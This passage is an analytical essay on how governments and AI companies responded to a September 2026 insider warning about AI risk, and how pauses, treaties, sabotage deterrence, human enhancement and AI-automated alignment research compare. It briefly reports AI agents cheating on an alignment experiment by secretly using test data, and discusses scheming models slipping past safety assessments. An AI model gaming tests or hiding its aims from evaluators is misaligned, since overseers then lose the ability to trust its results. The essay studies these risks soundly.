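Emergency powers to halt AI training and voting shares for every citizen will exist only if politicians want them. In September 2026, a warning about AI reached presidents, company heads and much of the public within days. That autumn is the best test so far of whether a change in people's beliefs can change the decisions that shape AI development.

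The public alarm began on 8 September, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. According to Huamani (2026), he had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI. In a post on X quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon warned that AI's own developers sincerely think it might wipe out humanity before 2030, and that many executives sound calmer in the press than in private. Forlini (2026) reported that the post had over 150 million views two days later.

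Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning spread when so many earlier ones from insiders hadn't. It probably helped that Coxon left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which made it hard to accuse him of talking up Anthropic's value. It probably also helped that senior colleagues who were staying agreed with him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

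The table counts the days from Coxon's post and sorts what followed into attention, talk, voluntary promises and binding limits.

| Date | Day | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | 0 | Coxon's post | Attention |
| By 14 September | 6 | Heads of OpenAI and Anthropic call for pacing AI development with China | Talk |
| 14 September | 6 | Trump and China's foreign ministry reject the idea | Talk |
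| September | – | Sanders–Casar bill | Talk, unless Congress passes it |
| 21 September | 13 | Finnish–Norwegian call for control of advanced AI | Talk |
| 25 September | 17 | White House announces a US–China dialogue and incident channel | Voluntary promise |
| 12 November | 65 | Nonprofits sue five AI developers | Talk, unless a court agrees |
| 16 November | 69 | US announces tighter limits on AI chips for China | Binding limit |
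| 19 November | 72 | Trump and Xi discuss "minimum guardrails" | Talk |
| 30 November | 83 | OpenAI proposes limits on AI capabilities | Talk |
| 4 December | 87 | Anthropic replies | Talk |

The only binding limit in the list restricts what China can buy, not what anyone may build.

### From a post to a summit

By the end of the first week, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had both called for coordinating the pace of AI development with China. The racing game would lead us to expect this from companies that fear a race but also fear losing it. The call also committed them to little, because it depended on an agreement between the US and Chinese governments, which both rejected on 14 September. That same day, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

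The Sanders–Casar bill would bind American developers whatever China did, but it has not become law, and it will expire on 3 January 2027, when the session ends, unless Congress passes it first. *Reason* magazine reported in November that Casar wanted the next Congress to give priority to a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI. This ban would more closely target the process METR measured at Anthropic, and legislators might find it easier to support than one that covers much of today's AI.

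On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). It had 22 signatories that day, from 20 countries and the European Commission, and others joined later. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, with enough access for independent evaluators, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

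The last request comes closest to a limit on ASI, but the signatories asked governments only to explore it. Neither the United States nor China signed. The prime minister of the Netherlands signed but didn't commit to using the leverage that ASML gives his country.

Chinese and American officials had meanwhile held a first session on AI, during trade talks shortly before President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trump played down the chances of more. Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026) reports that on the morning of 24 September he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China did too. But Xi urged safeguards at the White House that day, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026).

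The visit still produced promises of a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and of a channel for the two countries to warn each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) compares the channel with the Cold War "red telephone". Nobody has said publicly which incidents would justify using it. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) points out that it is also unclear who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

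Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, set a limit on the talks almost at once, saying that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

The name of the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue is misleading. "Super intelligence", or SI, is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and the White House uses it that way in releases such as *ICYMI* (2026). An official who promises to manage the risks of SI may be referring to chatbots. The White House said that both countries had agreed to the term, but *Urgent* (2026), a report of the agreement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the subject "artificial intelligence". So the existence of the dialogue doesn't show that the two governments have discussed limits on ASI.

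### Did the dialogue meet in November?

Both sides had said the next round would take place no later than November, but there is no clear public evidence that a formal session took place.

On 10 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio sounded less hopeful the same day. IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026) reports him saying that there had been conversations at a technical level but there was nothing to announce.

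Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control. The article mentions no session of the China-US AI dialogue. Five days later, a photo caption in Caixin's opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), on what the talks should cover next, still described the next round as set for November. Officials may have met privately, but an unannounced meeting gives other developers little reason to change their plans.

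In Shenzhen, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of the technology and wouldn't allow it. This was still a change from eight weeks earlier, in September, when he had wanted no new guardrails at all.

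China's side seems to have had a more concrete agenda. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to the Chinese state broadcaster, says people involved in the negotiations had left the practical questions for November because time was short in September. It lists what negotiators would need to settle:

- which risks count as major, and which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control;
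- which incidents each side must report, how quickly and in how much detail;
- what happens if one side fails to report.

The commentary sensibly points out that without reports nobody can build up a record of past incidents, which makes it hard to learn how the risks are changing. It also quotes Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, who thinks his state could act first while Washington is slow. California can regulate the companies based there, though it has no power to sign a treaty with China.

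### What the companies offered

On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models rather than waiting for politicians to act. The trade publication *Claims Journal* reported that they relied on California's laws against unfair business practices and cited the company leaders' own warnings about the danger. Candour like Hubinger's could therefore become a legal risk, and if companies respond by telling their staff to keep quiet, the public will know less. A court might also reasonably ask why judges should decide this before legislators have.

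OpenAI made the boldest voluntary offer of the autumn on 30 November, when Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before exceeding each limit. They also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

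The limits would need a measure, and OpenAI suggested perplexity, another way of expressing pretraining loss. Four days later, Kaplan replied for Anthropic, publishing the company's own figures and offering to work together, but he argued that perplexity is easy to game. A company that reached its limit could shift its effort to reinforcement learning, which perplexity doesn't capture, so the limit might change how companies train AI without slowing them down.

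Computing power isn't an easy substitute. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses that figure as its threshold, so a cap set at the same level would have missed those models.

Nearly three months after Coxon's post, two leading companies agreed that shared limits might be worth having but disagreed about how to measure them. This was more than they had offered in August, although neither had promised to stop at any particular point.

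### Did anything slow down?

The available figures on training, releases and spending show no slowdown. METR's work at Anthropic found that research was speeding up, but the work ran from August to October, so it covered only the first weeks after the alarm. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about a week later. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to *Fortune*. The company must have made many of those commitments before September, so the figure is weak evidence of how it reacted to the alarm, but it shows how expensive a sudden pause could be.

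Releases may slow later. On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Holding back a release wouldn't necessarily delay ASI, because a company can keep a model from its customers while using it to design the next one. The public would also see less of what the company had built. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Evidence of a real delay would have to come from training runs and internal use, which outsiders can rarely observe.

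### What the public wanted

American opinion was already on the side of caution before Coxon's post.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | About 5,000 US adults | Whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 2,000 US adults | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% not until experts prove it safe and controllable, or never |
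| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Americans | How concerned people are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | US adults | Whether AI is developing too fast or too slowly | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly |

These polls asked different questions, so they can't show how many minds Coxon changed. The Quinnipiac figure combines people who are very worried with people who are only somewhat worried, and the Future of Life Institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. But the evidence that Americans view AI negatively doesn't depend on any one question. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more Americans negative than positive about AI in every one. AP-NORC found that majorities in both parties said AI was moving too fast.

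This suggests that something other than a lack of public concern prevented stricter rules before September. Coxon's post probably brought more attention to the issue. Also, people can tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, so their answers don't show politicians how many voters would sacrifice cheaper services or a rising share price to slow it down.

### Three ways to read the autumn

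An optimist could point out that institutions responded within weeks. Twenty-two leaders signed a joint call within 13 days, and the United States and China announced an incident channel within 17 days. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union took about eight months after the Cuban missile crisis to agree on their hotline.

It is unclear how much of this was due to the alarm. The summit was the second of three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, and the signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call mentioned recent cases of AI systems getting round safeguards as well as warnings from scientists and executives. Coxon may have moved AI up an existing agenda. If so, that was still useful, but a similar alarm in a month without a summit might achieve less.

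Nothing in the list obliges any developer to do anything differently, but 88 days, the time from Coxon's post to 5 December, is a short time to judge by. Suppose that binding limits arrive at random, after an average of three years in a slow society and three months in a fast one. The chance of seeing none in 88 days is then about 92% in the slow society and 38% in the fast one. An autumn without binding limits is therefore about 2.4 times as likely if society is slow, which is modest evidence that it is. Concluding that limits will never come would be a mistake, but relying on them to come quickly would be a worse one, at least if the window could be as short as a year or two.

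The third reading is that the autumn tested the effect of public alarm, not of societal wisdom. Forlini complained that Coxon didn't say what people should do about the danger, which Forlini considered the most essential question. Societal wisdom includes judging what matters and acting together, and frightened people can do either badly. A wiser society might have noticed the same risk years earlier and defined a serious incident by September.

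This last reading seems right as far as it goes, and it means that one disappointing autumn doesn't refute the hope, though some disappointments should still count against it. In autumn 2026 the warning plainly reached the people who decide, which is half of what the third premise requires. The heads of two leading companies endorsed much of it, and two presidents discussed it in person, yet the pace of development didn't visibly change. Better judgment would face the same rivalries between companies and between states, and would have to do something about them that alarm didn't.

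### One developer is enough

In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers to warn about superintelligence, gave a reason to doubt any plan that relies mainly on persuading people. *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* sorts plans by how many people must cooperate. Some need only one capable group. Others need a majority, such as most voters in a country, and he thought these could sometimes work if campaigners had decades. The rest fail if even a few people refuse, and he called them unworkable. If superintelligence is deadly no matter who builds it, a plan that makes 99% of people wiser may still fail because of the other 1%.

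The arithmetic is harsh even for small numbers. Suppose that every developer able to build ASI independently has a 90% chance of holding back.

| Developers able to build ASI | Chance that all hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 81% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

As chips and algorithms improve, more developers will be able to build ASI, so the situation tends to get worse with time.

The companies' choices aren't independent. Once one company stops, its rivals have less reason to hurry, though they also have more to gain by carrying on alone. The objection is also much weaker against law than against persuasion, because a government can compel the reluctant companies on its territory and doesn't have to convince them all. If Washington and Beijing could each control all their own developers, only two parties would have to agree to stop, rather than ten or twenty, at least until other countries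 caught up. Yudkowsky himself drew this conclusion in 2023, when he called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, enforced by governments and with no exceptions for their own militaries.

Public understanding can matter a great deal if it leads to enforcement, and perhaps very little otherwise. Autumn 2026 produced plenty of public understanding but almost no enforcement. Redirecting AI development depends less on enforcement than delaying it does, because better testing at one leading company makes that company's systems safer whether or not others copy it. However, a careless rival could still get to ASI first.

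### Is political will the bottleneck?

Some campaigners conclude that the world has enough research to justify restraint but lacks politicians willing to act on it. Their best evidence comes from ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), Leticia García Martínez describes meetings with members of the British Parliament and the devolved legislatures, and reports that very few of them were up to date on AI or its dangers. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed the group's call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

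A small team won over a substantial number of legislators in about a year, before Coxon's post made the subject famous. This is encouraging evidence that legislators will listen. But those who agree to a meeting are probably more sympathetic than average, and signing a statement commits a backbencher to little. And most leading developers are outside British jurisdiction.

Politicians can lack the will to restrain AI for two reasons. A legislator may never have heard the case for restraint, in which case a good briefing can help. A president may have heard it and still prefer to stay ahead of a rival. Trump's statements in Shenzhen, where he accepted minimum guardrails and ruled out strong regulation, suggest that the second reason applies to him. Telling him more about the danger might not change his mind. He would need some assurance that China was also restraining itself, which depends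 partly on research into verification.

That autumn, governments and companies were also willing to act before the practical work was finished. Two governments agreed to report incidents without defining an incident, and two companies discussed a limit without an accepted way to measure it. Leaders who don't want to be bound can use vagueness as an excuse. But even an official who wanted to act in September had no agreed reporting threshold to propose to the other side, and a three-day summit left little time to write one.

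## How it compares with other long-shot strategies

The fourth premise holds only if work on institutions and collective judgment does at least as much good as the same effort would do elsewhere. A researcher who spends next year defining what counts as a serious AI incident, for example, can't spend that year teaching AI systems to be honest. The five main alternatives are getting AI to solve the alignment problem, halting development under inspection, deterring ASI projects with the threat of sabotage, making people smarter, and copying human brains into computers.

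### Letting AI solve alignment

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team before moving to Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of having AI do most of the research needed to make ASI safe. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, describe a typical version of the plan:

1. Developers build an AI agent that can run safety experiments, and confirm that it isn't scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden aim.
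2. Many copies of the agent work with people on making a slightly more capable successor safe.
3. Together they produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the successor isn't scheming.
4. If the risk looks low enough, the successor joins the workforce. The cycle repeats up to ASI, with AI doing more of the research each time.

Early results are impressive. In one test, a weak model taught a stronger one, much as people may have to teach systems cleverer than themselves. The score ran from 0, if the student did no better than its teacher, to 1, if it reached its own full ability. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in a week, and copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results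 then vanished in production.

The results of a later experiment held up better. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude agents up to 48 hours to correct one fault, such as deception or flattery, in a small AI model. The agents proposed training methods, tried each one for about half an hour on a single chip and checked the model's score. The teams reduced all ten faults in the study. The improvements carried over to a test the agents had never seen, and to models up to 4.7 times as large.

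Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced researchers to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for the same problems. The agents overtook the best human idea after about six hours on average, and they cost roughly $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents also cheated in 2.4% of runs, for instance by secretly using data from the test.

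This is real progress on faults that people can measure, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that the most important judgments in alignment can't be checked so directly. Nobody can safely release an ASI to find out whether it misbehaves, so researchers have to use indirect tests and decide how much those tests prove. If they train agents to satisfy human reviewers, the remaining mistakes will tend to be ones that reviewers don't notice. The result could be a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

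Adding more tests may not help much. Suppose that three tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, all three miss it one time in a thousand. If all three rest on the same false assumption, they could all miss it one time in ten. Agents with the same training are more likely to share such assumptions than a varied group of people. Physicists shared a false assumption for decades, that a substance called the aether carried light, but nothing terrible happened while they were wrong.

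Cotton-Barratt (2026) concludes in *Three types of automated alignment work* that AI will soon run plenty of safety experiments anyway, because the same skills are useful for making AI more capable. The harder task is the conceptual one of working out what an aligned system would be and how to measure it. Cotton-Barratt thinks that if AI could do this well, people's work on alignment would be more or less finished.

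Nobody can reliably say how much lead time that would take. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, says in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that human researchers would probably need more than a decade. A huge workforce of honest AI researchers, each as capable as a human expert and much faster, might do it in a few years. He thinks three months is nowhere near enough, yet the leading companies are only a few months apart.

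### A halt that both sides can check

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty to stop ASI from arriving before people know how to build it safely. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that the United States and China lead a coalition with these rules:

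- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, and any run above 10²² needs approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility.
- Governments restrict research that leads towards ASI or would make the treaty harder to verify.

The halt could last for decades. Conditions for ending it might include a years-long record of solving alignment problems, broad agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse.

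The limit on training is a hundred times lower than the threshold in California's law. The research ban is the most controversial part of the proposal, but Scher and colleagues have a good reason for it. If algorithms kept improving about threefold each year, a training run at the proposed limit would match today's runs at California's threshold in a little over four years.

Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the forbidden research, so inspectors could interview many of them and protect whistleblowers. But *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that AI will probably automate much of this research. Interviews would then reveal less, and inspectors would have to learn what the chips were doing.

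*AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors released in July, is less strict. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that they think people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it. In their scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI outperforms the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Companies publish their research instead of stopping it, so that outsiders can spot dangerous practices and other countries can catch up. Life would still change extremely fast, with only 8% of Americans having jobs by 2037 and most people living on a dividend from the AI economy.

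The plan gives a 5–20% chance that something like it will happen. Even if it did, Kokotajlo would put the chance of total catastrophe at about 15%.

So far the two governments have agreed on much less. In November the White House said that Trump and Xi both wanted people to stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how that would work. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist yet, and suggest building up to it in stages.

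A signed agreement might also get harder to keep. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up if it cheated, which would give the leader time to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause. After two years, catching up takes less than six months, so inspectors have to detect cheating much faster. At some point the inspections needed to deter cheating cost more than the pause is worth to one of the countries.

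| Assumption in Gan's example | How long the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do matching, verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It can't start |

Plan A needs its pause to hold for 60 months. Gan's figures are illustrative, but the problem they illustrate is real, and Kokotajlo's team anticipated it. Under their plan, the chips added since the deal began would be destroyed if it collapsed. Each country could hold a switch that disabled the other's new data centres, or both could build them in third countries, where destroying them would be less likely to start a war. This would remove much of the advantage a cheater gained by waiting. Each government would also have to give its rival the power to shut down a large part of its economy, which is a lot to ask when the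 two haven't yet defined a reportable incident.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a kind of restraint that doesn't need a treaty. They argue that a country that saw a rival about to build ASI would have good reason to disable the project, covertly if possible and by force if necessary. If every government expects this, all should be deterred from trying. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

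They think a rough version already exists, because ASI projects need large facilities that are hard to hide. The lead time would therefore be short. Governments would still have to make the threat safer, for example by agreeing which projects are destabilising and putting data centres far from cities.

Mowshowitz replies in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that deterrence works only if each government believes that a rival takes superintelligence seriously and would act to stop it, and that the action would either succeed or lead to total war. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly bet that nobody would go far enough to prevent it. A nuclear test is also unmistakable, whereas governments may not know that a rival is close to superintelligence, or may prefer not to know.

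The events of 2026 support these doubts. After Trump dismissed the danger from AI as a hoax, rivals had less reason to believe he would risk a war over it.

Successful sabotage would probably delay a project by months, and Mowshowitz isn't sure a few months would matter much. The worst outcome is a war between nuclear powers, perhaps over a project that wasn't close to ASI. Plan A's switches seem like a better use of the same idea because both sides would agree to them in advance.

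### Smarter people and copied brains

Yudkowsky and some other supporters of a halt would use the time to raise human intelligence. Smarter researchers might solve problems that today's researchers can't, and they would still have human attachments and a stake in human survival.

The most developed method is to use genetic predictions to choose among embryos during fertility treatment. American companies were selling predictions of intelligence in 2025. The gain depends on how accurate the predictions are. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that picking the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points if scientists could read nearly all the relevant genetic differences. Karavani and colleagues found in 2019 that the predictors of the time would add about 2.5 points. Editing genes, or selecting over several generations of cells in a laboratory, might achieve far more, but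 nobody knows whether either would be safe for the children.

Even a perfect technique would be slow, because a child conceived in 2027 would be about 25 in 2053. Some supporters hope to edit genes in adult brains instead, which would avoid the wait, but nobody has shown that this can make people smarter. The side effects could also be serious. Rich families would probably benefit first, parents might feel pressed to take part, and some health problems might not appear for decades.

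Whole brain emulation would create a working copy of a brain on a computer. Anders Sandberg and Bostrom set out the steps in a 2008 roadmap: scan the tissue in fine detail, turn the images into a model of every neuron and connection, and simulate it. A copied researcher might think much faster than the original, and there could be thousands of copies. People would also have a better idea of what an emulated mind wanted than of what an artificial one wanted.

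By 2024 scientists had mapped an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 they published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, more than 600,000 times as many as the fly's. If the number of neurons in the largest fully mapped brain doubled every year, it would take about 19 years to reach the human number. Emulating a brain also takes more than a map. Scientists mapped a worm's 302 neurons in 1986 and still couldn't fully reproduce its behaviour from the map decades later.

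AI could speed up both kinds of research, and it already does much of the tracing in brain maps. But an AI powerful enough to complete the research in a few years might be close to ASI. Partial success with emulation could make matters worse, because engineers might learn enough from the brain to build better AI before anyone could copy a person. Someone who owned a copied mind could also abuse it or run a million copies of it.

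### The strategies side by side

| Strategy | Lead time | Who must cooperate | Value of partial success | Worst side effect | If it comes late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Societal improvement | Months for some tools, years or decades for institutions | Few people for a tool, rival states for a delay | High, since better decisions help with other dangers too | Better organised races, cartels or coups | May still affect who controls ASI |
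| AI-led alignment research | Unknown, perhaps a few years with expert-level AI | Every developer close to ASI | Safer systems, but also false confidence | People trust a dangerous ASI | Possibly no second chance |
| Verified halt | Years to negotiate | The United States and China, then nearly everyone with enough chips | Moderate, because even a short halt gives time | Lasting surveillance, or a faster race if it collapses | Must restrict the use of existing models as well as training |
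| Threat of sabotage | Short, on its authors' account | A few rival powers, without a treaty | Perhaps months per project | Nuclear war | Probably useless against a working ASI |
| Human enhancement | About 25 years or more | A few scientists and many willing parents | High, but slow to appear | Inequality, coercion and harm to children | Too late to help with the first ASI |
| Whole brain emulation | Probably decades | A few well-funded laboratories | Mixed, as it could speed up AI | Abuse of copied minds | Too late to help with the first ASI |

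Societal improvement has the advantage of still being useful if it succeeds only partly or late. A better forecasting service helps even if ASI isn't delayed, while an alignment method that almost works may be fatal. The disadvantages are that societal improvement takes a long time to work and, when the aim is delay, needs the same rivals to cooperate as a treaty does.

Human enhancement and emulation look weakest without help from another strategy. Under the illustrative odds used earlier, ASI has only a 25% chance of taking longer than 12 years, so a 25-year project would rarely finish in time. Even if Plan A delayed ASI to 2040, the first enhanced children would still be at school. Both strategies need a delay closer to the decades-long halt that Scher and colleagues propose.

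### What is a delay for?

A halt also depends on people with good judgment to sign it and keep it. An agreement that ran from 2029 to 2040 would have to survive the American presidential elections of 2032 and 2036, and a president who thought the danger exaggerated could withdraw. Improving institutions is therefore partly a way of making a treaty possible, so the two strategies overlap.

Some critics object that delay doesn't make anyone careful, because politicians could lose interest as soon as the pressure eased while companies kept stockpiling chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* recommends judging any proposal, from a ban on data centres to weaker safety rules, by whether its supporters know where it would lead.

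That is a sound test, and the more detailed proposals meet it better than a simple demand to stop. Scher and colleagues say what would have to be true before the halt ended. Plan A would use the pause to put huge numbers of expert-level AIs to work on alignment, and would extend the pause indefinitely if the AIs failed. But a delay can be worth having even without a complete plan, because it gives people more time to find one, provided that the danger doesn't grow in the meantime. With AI it might, which is why the growing stock of chips that Gan describes matters so much.

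People who want a delay also disagree about how long it should be. Some think the first months do the most good, because people solve the easier problems first and stop being taken by surprise. Others think a short delay achieves little because several problems all need solving. Kokotajlo, for example, worries about misuse, mass unemployment, world war and extreme concentration of power as well as loss of control.

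Suppose that each problem has a 50% chance of being solved without a delay, and that every extra decade halves the chance of failure.

| Delay | One problem solved | Five independent problems all solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 3% |
| 10 years | 75% | 24% |
| 20 years | 88% | 51% |
| 30 years | 94% | 72% |

The first decade of delay does the most good if there is one problem to solve, but the second adds more than the first if there are five. Real problems aren't independent, and solving some may be enough to survive, so the truth is probably in between. Short delays are also much easier to get. Scher and colleagues think the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone before a Chinese company caught up, and perhaps a couple of years if China paused too but the halt wasn't enforced elsewhere.

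A more basic objection is that human defences only delay the danger. Treaties lapse, inspectors miss things, and dangerous inventions keep coming. An aligned ASI might protect people more reliably than any human institution, and do so permanently. On this view, the best use of talent is to get alignment right as soon as possible.

This is the strongest argument for putting alignment first. But an ASI able to settle such matters would have to override governments or take orders from one of them, and the others would have reason to resist. Its makers could tell it to preserve existing institutions and step in only to prevent catastrophe. Someone would still have to choose those instructions, though, and a company or state that had won a race to build ASI might choose ones that served its own interests. An aligned ASI could therefore end the danger only if people had first made some fairly good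 decisions about who would control it.

### Where the next year of work helps most

AI-led alignment research is probably the most likely of these strategies to succeed on its own. Treaties and sabotage only postpone ASI, while human enhancement and brain emulation would probably come too late. A wise enough society could choose not to build ASI, but it would need more than wisdom to work out how to build it safely.

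That doesn't settle where additional people or money should go. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) urges researchers to examine the opportunity costs of particular technical approaches, and the automation results are a good reason to do so. If an agent costs $4 an hour and can beat a specialist's first idea within a day, another specialist running similar experiments adds little, while someone who can work out what the experiments should measure adds more. Cotton-Barratt notes that AI able to do this conceptual work would also help with strategy, so this part of alignment overlaps with building tools for better judgment.

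When strategies depend on one another, the least likely one limits the overall chance of success most. Suppose a halt succeeds only if governments sign it (10%), inspection works (50%), and researchers solve alignment in the time gained (60%). The chance of all three is 3%.

| Improvement | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|
| None | 3.0% |
| Alignment rises from 60% to 65% | 3.3% |
| Inspection rises from 50% to 55% | 3.3% |
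| Signing rises from 10% to 15% | 4.5% |
| Inspection rises to 55% and makes signing 12% likely | 4.0% |

Political agreement is the least likely step, so adding five points to its probability helps the most, though those points may also be the hardest to gain directly. The last row shows an indirect way, since a working inspection device gives a president one less reason to refuse an agreement.

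Kokotajlo recommends that people who understand hardware test verification devices and build auditing tools that protect companies' secrets. The first equipment for Plan A would cost less than $10 billion, which is small compared with Anthropic's spending commitments. Confidential monitoring has few commercial buyers, so one more team could make a large difference.

The fourth premise therefore seems to hold for only some kinds of societal improvement. Inspection tools, draft agreements and better ways of judging safety evidence can compete with alignment research as uses of the next year of work, partly because alignment research needs them too. General efforts to improve education or public debate are less promising if time is short, because they take longer and mostly benefit people who don't make decisions about ASI.

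## What would have to be true for it to pay off

Even a good inspection tool can affect ASI only if several conditions hold. The table lists them, with a cautious and a hopeful guess at the chance that each holds if all the earlier ones do.

| Condition | Cautious guess | Hopeful guess |
|---|---|---|
| The improvement arrives in time | 46% | 46% |
| It is large enough to matter | 20% | 50% |
| It reaches the people who decide | 30% | 60% |
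| They choose restraint or redirection | 50% | 70% |
| Rivals keep to it | 40% | 70% |
| All five | 0.6% | 7% |

The 46% is the chance of finishing a six-year project in time under the illustrative odds used earlier. The other figures are also guesses. The 20% is cautious because there is no well-documented case of an AI forecasting or fact-checking tool changing a major government decision. The 50% allows for people like Bostrom, who have thought hard about the danger and still see a case for hurrying.

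Two people could disagree only moderately about each step and still reach overall estimates that differ by a factor of twelve. Small improvements can also matter a lot. Raising the cautious 20% to 30% increases the final figure by half, from about 0.6% to about 0.8%.

The last condition may deserve more than 40%. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill argues that the leaders of both the United States and China would probably want to slow down a very rapid intelligence explosion, because an economy that doubled every six months would threaten whoever was in power. Each government would also probably notice if the other sped up, so they could respond to each other repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier than in a one-off game. But MacAskill concedes that progress might be so fast at its peak that a cheater could leap ahead before anyone found out. In that case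 the two governments might have only one or two chances to respond to each other.

### Why multiplying can mislead

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which put Trump's overall chance at about 2%, and Trump won. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky blames the method as well as bad luck. People underestimate how much success in the earlier stages should raise their estimates for the later ones. They also overlook other routes to the same result and tend to give every stage a middling probability. Ten stages at 70% each come to less than 3%, so splitting a plan into enough stages can make it look hopeless.

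The first of these errors could be large here. Suppose there's an even chance that governments and companies respond to good evidence, and nobody yet knows whether they do.

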